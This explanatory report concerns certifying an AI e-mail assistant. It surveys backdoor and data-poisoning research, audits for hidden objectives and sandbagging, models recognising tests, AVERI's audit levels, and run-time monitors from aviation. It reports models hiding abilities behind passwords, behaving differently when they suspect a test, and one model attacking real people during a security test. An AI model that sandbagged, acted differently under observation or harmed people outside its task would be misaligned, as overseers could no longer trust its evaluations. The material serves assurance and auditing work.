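Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

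x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

To compute 20 + 30 with u = 7, the user asks the program for 20 + 7, then for 30 − 7, and then for the sum of the two answers, which should still be 50. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, errors become rare. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular question gains nothing, because the user never asks the program that question directly.

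Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for prediction tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a yes-or-no function with a similarly simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender only has to query the model, and the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not it had a backdoor. The method requires strong assumptions about the task, but none about the model that the defender cannot check. The paper shows that some assumption about the task is unavoidable.

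Nobody knows how to split an office e-mail into random messages whose correct replies could be combined into the correct reply to the original.

The 2022 paper proposed a different defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. According to the 2024 paper, the defence is ineffective against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs around a chosen one.

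### How few poisoned documents are enough

A model can contain a backdoor even if its supplier is honest. Language models learn largely from text on the public web, where an attacker can publish documents in the hope that suppliers will collect them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such documents an attacker needs. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

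The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for models of that size would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

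The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a model to its job. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an assistant forward files under particular conditions might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the realistic safety training that follows. Another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Commercial models can have many more than 13 billion weights, but the results give no reason to think that size protects them.

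Certifiers should therefore be wary when a supplier describes its data in percentages. If the supplier of the 13-billion-weight model had screened 99.99% of its text, about 15,000 documents of this length would have gone unscreened.

Attackers who can only poison data face a limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels, meaning the responses that the poisoned examples teach. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. This result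 does not apply to the 2022 constructions, because they do not rely on labels.

Reconstructing a rule is a different task from discovering that a model has one, and an evaluator who has never found a trigger has no labelled examples. The result is more useful after an incident, when logs may contain enough triggered messages for the office to work out the rule and block every message that fits it.

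### Auditing exercises

Researchers have also tested auditors by giving them models with hidden behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced exercises in which some teams train models to pursue hidden objectives and other teams, with different kinds of access, try to detect those objectives. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never revealed its hidden objective under realistic conditions, whereas methods that split its internal activity into recognisable features could. This favours white-box access, but the results of later exercises are less clear.

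Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing.

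Training on a single correct worked answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. As in the theoretical work, the underperformance was easier to remove than to detect. The training worked reliably only with an example from the affected test, so a certifier would have to know which ability to check. The exercise involved one team of auditors and too few models to estimate a general detection rate.

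In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger exercise with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue.

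None of the tools that read or changed the models' internals did as well. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with demonstrations of the behaviour. A tool meant to steer models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The auditor often failed to use the evidence from a tool, so a more capable auditor might benefit more from white-box access.

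The best tools worked from outside, but they needed more control than a chat window provides, such as letting the model continue raw text without the usual user and assistant turns. A certification body could ask for this access even if the supplier refuses to hand over the weights.

Lamerton and Roger trained a much narrower behaviour into three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. The models were to encourage political violence and similar acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. They did so about 70% of the time under those conditions and almost never under similar ones. Auditors tried five ways of questioning the models from outside. They detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the highest detection rate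 for any method and model was 17%.

Screening the training data worked better. A language model rated conversations, sampled 100 at a time, for signs of concern. It picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. A sample of that size would almost certainly have missed the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, so a supplier would have to screen nearly all the data.

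### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a component works the same way in the laboratory as in use. This is reasonable for a fingerprint sensor's network, because an image of a finger contains no clue of a test. It is less reasonable for a language model, whose input may contain many such clues, including invented names, inconsistent replies from software tools, or an obstacle that seems too convenient.

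AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being tested, and the figure doesn't measure how often it behaved differently as a result.

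Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators used readings of the model's internals to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

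A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of test cases if it took them for real. Its chance of getting through 50 independent cases without a fault is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

A clean result would therefore be strong evidence against such a fault rate. Now suppose the model recognises 96% of the cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 4% × 10% = 0.4% of cases, and its chance of a clean result would be

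0.996^50 ≈ 82%

The evaluators would need about 1,300 clean cases to get equally strong evidence, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test. This is a pessimistic case chosen for illustration, and AISI's 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because of what they thought the tests were for. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

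Evaluators should still count bad behaviour against a model that thinks it is in a test, because a model can mistake reality for a test, and a buyer has little reason to excuse a fault on those grounds. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people outside the task during an AISI security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

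Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may know it is being tested. AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two other Claude models, but could not rule out that knowing they were being evaluated had changed their behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for signs of deception, found no serious misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

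More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the replies of any software tools. Inconsistent replies can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. For the e-mail assistant, a laboratory could insert hidden instructions into the office's own past correspondence and run the assistant with its real software on a copy of the office's files.

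Evaluators may also find it harder to tell when a model suspects a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A later model might score below 96% only because it wrote down fewer of its suspicions.

### Claims that tests can support

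A laboratory can certify that a particular version of the assistant resisted a stated set of attacks in a stated number of attempts. It can also report how realistic the tests were and how often the model appeared to recognise them. More tests would strengthen the certified claim, but they still would not show that the model has no backdoor or will behave the same way in use.

Developers might expect white-box access to close this gap, and some schemes for grading audits require deeper access at their higher levels. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them. With it, evaluators can alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which they cannot do through conversation alone.

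Even with white-box access, evaluators cannot prove that a model has no faults, though they have more ways to find them. For the two networks in the 2022 proofs, even complete access would not reveal the backdoor. For language models, the difficulty is more practical, because the available tools miss many hidden behaviours and sometimes raise false alarms. Access to the weights alone would therefore not justify giving the assistant a higher level. A certification body would do better to ask what the evaluators had looked for and whether their methods had found similar behaviour deliberately planted in other models.

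## AI Assurance Levels: grading audits of frontier developers

Only the supplier of the e-mail assistant's model can tell a certifier how the model was trained and tested, and the supplier wants to sell it. Outside auditors could check the supplier's account. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, proposed a scale for grading such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Miles Brundage, previously a policy chief at OpenAI, describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. He credits the proposal to co-authors at dozens of organisations.

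The four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a developer of frontier AI. AVERI uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. The audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

AVERI wants auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. Auditors might test a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company might relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. It might guard its public interface well but store the weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

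### What auditors do at each level

| Level | Duration | Access added at this level | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its interface, in several versions; written statements; key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
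| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant system, decision or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the computing hardware; short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

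AAL-1 auditors get more access than ordinary customers. They can read the model's written reasoning, see the scores it gives to possible next words, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities and compare the company's policies with its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditors would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and they could not discover a model the company had not mentioned.

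At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, remove all its safeguards, and look for signs that a model is hiding abilities. They also check most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. They could then confirm, for example, that the company had reported its test results accurately and followed its own rules for releasing the model. This work can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but not problems outside the sample or careful fraud.

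AAL-3 auditors can look wherever they want and review major decisions as the company makes them. They could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is for companies that may have both the resources and the motive to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. AVERI borrowed much of this from arms control and thinks it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors could then confirm whether a company had kept to agreed limits on training, even if it had tried to evade them.

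### Why the recommendations stop at AAL-2

AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives outsiders more to rely on than the company's own assessment. AVERI's very rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000, which is comparable to that of a Common Criteria evaluation.

AVERI recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their systems are the least understood and could do the most harm, so a mistaken audit would have worse consequences. This group might include, for example, any company that had released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026, AVERI expected such audits to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

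AVERI considered AAL-3 very difficult at that time and AAL-4 infeasible. With enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, at a cost of several million dollars a year. The main technical obstacle is completeness, since auditors must show that the company has not left out anything important. They could compare the computing power the company owns with the work it says it has done, but even a small gap in the records could hide a large model. If the company's chips can perform 10^28 operations a year and its records account for 99% of them, the missing 1% is 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation above which Illinois law treats a company as a frontier developer.

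Auditors would also need to know when a model or its safeguards change. A company could show that it was still running the audited model by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. But these proofs require too much computation to be practical at this scale. A simpler option is a data diode, a device that lets information out of a data centre but not in. It could send auditors a few agreed measurements.

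The remaining obstacle is secrecy, because auditors need the same information that competitors or foreign governments would like to steal. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their information private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Solving all these problems would establish what the company had done, but not what its model will do. Even an honest company's model may contain a hidden backdoor or behave differently in tests. AVERI acknowledges that unknown weaknesses in alignment methods remain a source of uncertainty at AAL-3.

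### How the scale differs from the EALs

An EAL describes the evidence about one version of one product, whereas an AAL describes an audit of a company and its systems. The difference is smallest at AAL-1, where auditors examine a single system and learn about the company mainly as it affects that system.

Under the Common Criteria, a product's developer writes the claims in a security target, often following a protection profile. AVERI's auditors would start with the company's own safety claims and policies, then add relevant laws and industry standards. They could widen the audit if they found something worrying. This flexibility is useful, but there are no agreed detailed criteria yet, so two auditors might hold the same company to different standards.

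Unlike an EAL, which a product receives only if it passes, an AAL does not imply a pass, because auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A supplier that advertised an "AAL-3 audit" without its conclusion would be telling customers only how thorough the audit was.

The scales also assume different adversaries. Higher EALs require resistance to more capable outside attackers, while higher AALs require auditors to trust the company less. The supplier of the e-mail assistant's model could be completely honest about it, and any competent attacker could still fool the model.

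The Common Criteria specify the evidence for each level in enough detail for a laboratory to give a verdict on every item. AVERI calls its levels preliminary sketches. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are clear enough to plan an audit around, but terms such as "months" and "extensive" documentation leave room for dispute about which level an audit has reached.

### What a supplier's audit would tell the assistant's certifier

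AVERI's scale does not cover companies that only build products on other firms' models, so the assistant's developer could not obtain an AAL of its own. The scale also focuses on models whose weights are secret. If the developer had downloaded an open-weight model, only part of the proposal would apply.

Suppose instead that the developer rents a closed model and the supplier has had an audit. The certifier would want answers to questions such as these:

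| Question | AAL-1 audit | AAL-2 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the audited model the one customers receive? | The supplier says so | Auditors compare the two models' statistical signatures |
| Could someone have tampered with the training? | The supplier describes its process | Auditors examine security documents and samples of data and logs |
| Does the model obey hidden instructions? | Known only if auditors chose to test this | Auditors may attack the model or repeat the supplier's tests |
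| Is it safe with this assistant's tools and permissions? | Not tested | Not tested, unless the audit included a similar system |

The AAL-1 audit would add little to an EAL1 evaluation of the assistant. The audit mainly tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a model that lacks them may still forward the office's correspondence to a stranger.

An AAL-2 audit would be more useful, especially for the development evidence that EAL3 requires and only the supplier holds. A certification body might accept the auditors' work on the training site instead of sending its own evaluators. But auditors who read samples of the training data would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. The obstacle at EAL2 would also remain, because the audit does not include an explanation of why text in an e-mail cannot change what the model does.

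The audit's value for prompt injection depends on what the supplier claims. Suppose the supplier reports that its model obeyed 1% of hidden instructions in tests, and AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the tests and get the same figure. The certifier can then trust the figure, but it is not reassuring. If an attacker sends 100 such messages and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

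1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The true rate for the assistant could be higher or lower because its developer has added different instructions, filters and tools. According to AVERI, an audit of a company that builds on a model can be fully credible only if the model itself is also audited. AVERI also calls for separate assessments of how each customer uses the model.

The supplier's AAL should therefore not carry over to the assistant. The certifier could still reuse individual findings if the supplier shared the relevant parts of the report, much as chip makers do under the composition rules for smart cards. Under AVERI's proposal, the full report goes to the company's leaders and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary. The certifier would need the kinds of detail in a chip's report, plus a list of the changes that would invalidate the findings, so that it could make the assistant's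 certificate lapse if any of them occurred.

### Audits carried out by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known audit report states its own AAL. AVERI classifies a 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as among the first at AAL-1. METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using evidence that included test results, the behaviour of models already in use, and non-public information from Anthropic.

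METR has since reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research and development, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public report (METR, 2026). The companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, but METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

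Anthropic gave six METR researchers much deeper access in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). They received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use. Anthropic can require the researchers to remove information in narrow, predefined categories but cannot veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

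This is the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do limited reviews and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The tiers grade access and freedom to publish, but not how much confidence a reader should have in the findings. They are also hard to match with AALs. METR's access seems to go beyond AAL-1, but staff may not share details of the models' architecture, so it falls short of the unrestricted access at AAL-3.

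OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and access to staff, depending on the assignment. For example, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These agreements give evaluators deep access to particular subjects, but an AAL-2 audit also needs a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit.

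These arrangements are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document in September promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

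### What US states will require

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. The law, SB 315, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). Auditors check whether the developer follows its safety framework. Full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets redacted summaries (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no equivalent audit duty.

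An annual compliance audit could resemble AAL-1 or AAL-2, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see. It would help the assistant's certifier only if the supplier's framework covered prompt injection, but these frameworks focus on catastrophic risks.

California has instead regulated the auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires companies to be audited, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. From 2029, auditors who check compliance with state law must register, but the governor has since made some of the laws' deadlines about a year earlier. He also asked experts to consider placing verification organisations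 inside frontier companies. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes a separate law, SB 1119, which does require independent audits, but only of child safety in companion chatbots.

### Whether the audits would be worth trusting

Auditors who depend on a few AI companies for income have a reason to please them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations and some of their staff may own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares a market for AI auditors to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if one would not give a risky package of loans the top grade.

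AVERI accepts much of this criticism. It would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, publish conflicts of interest, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can raise doubts about independence. AVERI suspects those limits may be too strict for frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

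AVERI also wants to end direct payment by the audited company, but requires this only at AAL-3 and above. At the two levels that auditors can realistically offer now, the company may still choose and pay them. Common Criteria laboratories have the same conflict of interest, but a certification body reviews their work. AVERI proposes an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Such a body would have to be willing to punish auditors. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

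Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold, and a smaller share from a bigger company. It would be a heavier burden on a small developer. If audits remain voluntary, careful companies will also have an expense that careless competitors can avoid. AVERI expects automation to reduce some costs, although auditors may need to spend the savings on more testing.

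The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. The House sponsor of the Illinois law told CBS News that specialist firms and large accounting firms can do the work (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). But METR, one of the specialists, already has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and accounting firms would need people who can test a model. AVERI suggests combining specialists and accounting firms under a lead auditor, training academic researchers and introducing formal accreditation. It warns that demanding more audits than qualified people can perform would encourage corner-cutting.

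Critics also disagree about how strict the rules for auditors should be. TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would require private firms to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. But detailed standards could lead companies to prepare for the listed tests and auditors to overlook everything else. AVERI proposes fixing the goals and letting the methods change, while an oversight body checks whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This check would be particularly valuable for the AALs, because a certifier cannot rely on a grade that depends on which auditor awarded it.

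## Aircraft and machinery: limiting an unassured function with an assured monitor

Auditors and testers try to find out how far a model can be trusted, while safety engineers who work on aircraft and machinery often assume that a complicated part will eventually misbehave. They don't rely on that part in the safety argument, and they concentrate their evidence on a simpler part that can overrule it.

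In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of limiting an unassured function with an assured monitor to the simplex architecture of 1998, in which a high-assurance controller protects a high-performance one. Lui Sha, who helped develop the architecture, later described its principle as using simplicity to control complexity.

Aviation authorities normally require design-time assurance, which means separate evidence for each piece of hardware and software on board. A manufacturer can rarely produce this evidence for a neural network, or for a bought-in component whose source code it has never seen. Developers can use run-time assurance instead, or combine it with the usual evidence. The main standard for run-time assurance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), whose 2021 edition replaced one from 2017.

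### The parts of the system

The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. It could be a learned autopilot, or any other hardware or software that nobody developed to aviation standards. Four assured parts surround it:

- The input manager checks sensor data before the other assured parts use it, for example by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft behaves.
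- The safety monitor continuously watches the aircraft, the complex function or both for signs of misbehaviour.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time, which the monitor selects.
- The recovery function is a backup that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a German study of cargo drones that fly low over unpopulated land. The monitor compares the drone's position with a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. In another example, a learning autopilot flies a small plane. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured backup takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

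The monitor, the switch and the backup around a complex function need the assurance level that the function's job would otherwise require. Aviation grades development assurance from E up to A, and a safety assessment sets the level according to the harm a failure could cause. If the job requires level A, all three parts need level A. A developer therefore cannot choose a modest level for a dangerous function, although the Common Criteria would allow this.

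In return, the developer can use components without source code and can upgrade the complex function with little recertification work. That would suit products built on frequently replaced language models.

### Conditions for the argument to hold

Engineers must be able to describe the safe region in terms that a simple program can check, such as altitude, speed and distance from a boundary. ASTM calls the limits of this region "predefined bounds" and counts any violation of them as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system.

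The backup also needs time to act, so the monitor has to intervene before the aircraft reaches a bound. The 2017 edition of the standard divided this time into processing the sensor data, deciding, starting the backup and completing the manoeuvre. A drone flying straight towards its geofence at 25 metres per second might need half a second to process the data, half a second to decide and switch, and four seconds to turn away. In those five seconds it could cover up to 125 metres, or 175 metres with a tailwind of 10 metres per second, so the monitor should intervene at least 175 metres inside the fence. A wider margin would be safer but would reduce the usable area and cause more false alarms, which undermine users' confidence in the system.

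Monitoring and recovery must both be possible wherever the complex function operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe how designers go through the intended operating conditions, such as the range of speeds, and check at each point whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and whether a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid operation under those conditions.

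Finally, the monitor and backup should not fail for the same reasons as the complex function. A monitor that took its altitude from the learned autopilot's estimate would repeat any error in that estimate. This condition is stricter than non-interference between certified parts, because parts that cannot interfere with each other may still depend on the same faulty sensor.

### Calculating the hazard rate

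Let f be the number of times per flight hour that the complex function does something dangerous. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses this or the backup fails to correct it, and let s be the rate at which the assured parts cause a hazard through their own faults. The hazard rate h is then

h = f · m + s

Suppose the function misbehaves once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one case in 10,000, and the assured parts cause one hazard in 100 million hours. These figures are illustrative. They give

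h = 10^−3 × 10^−4 + 10^−8 = 1.1 × 10^−7

This is about one hazard in 9 million flight hours, compared with one in 1,000 hours without the monitor.

The result is sensitive to shared causes of failure, because m is the probability that the monitor misses a failure when the function has already misbehaved. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a faulty altimeter that also misleads the monitor, m rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, and the hazard rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours. The designer could miss this increase if every test of the monitor used a working altimeter.

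For an unexamined model, nobody knows f, so a cautious certifier must set it to its worst value. If each flight lasts an hour and the backup keeps control for the rest of the flight once it takes over, the worst case is a function that misbehaves on every flight. Then f = 1, and

h = m + s ≈ 10^−4

The safety claim now depends entirely on the assured parts, and the expected interval between hazards is 10,000 hours. ASTM permits the monitor to return control to the complex function after each recovery, which would shorten that interval. If the function misbehaved every minute, the monitor would have 60 chances an hour to miss something, and the interval would fall to about 170 hours. Certifiers should ask how many recoveries the system allows before the backup keeps control.

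To restore the original hazard rate with f = 1, the designer would need a miss probability of about 1 in 10 million. By the rule of 3, showing this through tests alone would take about 30 million error-free trials. The designer therefore has to rely on analysis, which is the main reason for keeping the monitor simple. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends formal methods for verifying that the architecture allows only safe behaviour, even though the learned part may behave unexpectedly. Such proofs are feasible for a simple comparison of positions.

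Testing the complex function can recover some of the loss. After 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 1,000, if service conditions resemble the test conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that designers can take partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function. ASTM also sees a use for automotive parts with a long service history, and service history matters as evidence for medical devices too.

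### Grading the technology and its influence

Makers of industrial machinery use similar reasoning under IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close. Some functional safety standards forbid AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on where AI might still fit, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

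An example classification in the report divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III technology, they know of no such methods. One component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

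A second scale describes how much influence the AI has on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Operates within the safety-related system, which can make automated decisions with it |
| A2 | Operates within the safety-related system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers to develop a safety-related system that can make automated decisions |
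| B2 | Helps engineers to develop a safety-related system, without automated decisions |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on any safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

Engineers can use Class I technology at every level under existing standards. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology must meet extra requirements, and Class III has no known route to acceptance. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, and the AI may continue learning in operation. A program that optimises a factory's schedule could qualify for level D if it runs in a sandbox, an enclosed software environment from which it cannot reach the safety functions.

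A bought-in language model with no development record would most naturally belong to Class III, so its developer would have to aim for level D. An assured monitor does not guarantee level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an unreliable autopilot does this to its monitor. On a strict reading, the autopilot would stay at level C, where Class III has no accepted method. The designer's best argument for level D would be that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe however often the autopilot misbehaves, which requires the calculated hazard rate to be acceptable with f at its worst value.

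TR 5469 describes methods but does not impose requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Certifiers do not yet have a finished version to cite. The third part, which contains examples, completed its committee-draft voting and comment period on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

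### What EASA asks of learned components

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance in anticipation of formal rules. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, manage the data, document the training, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.

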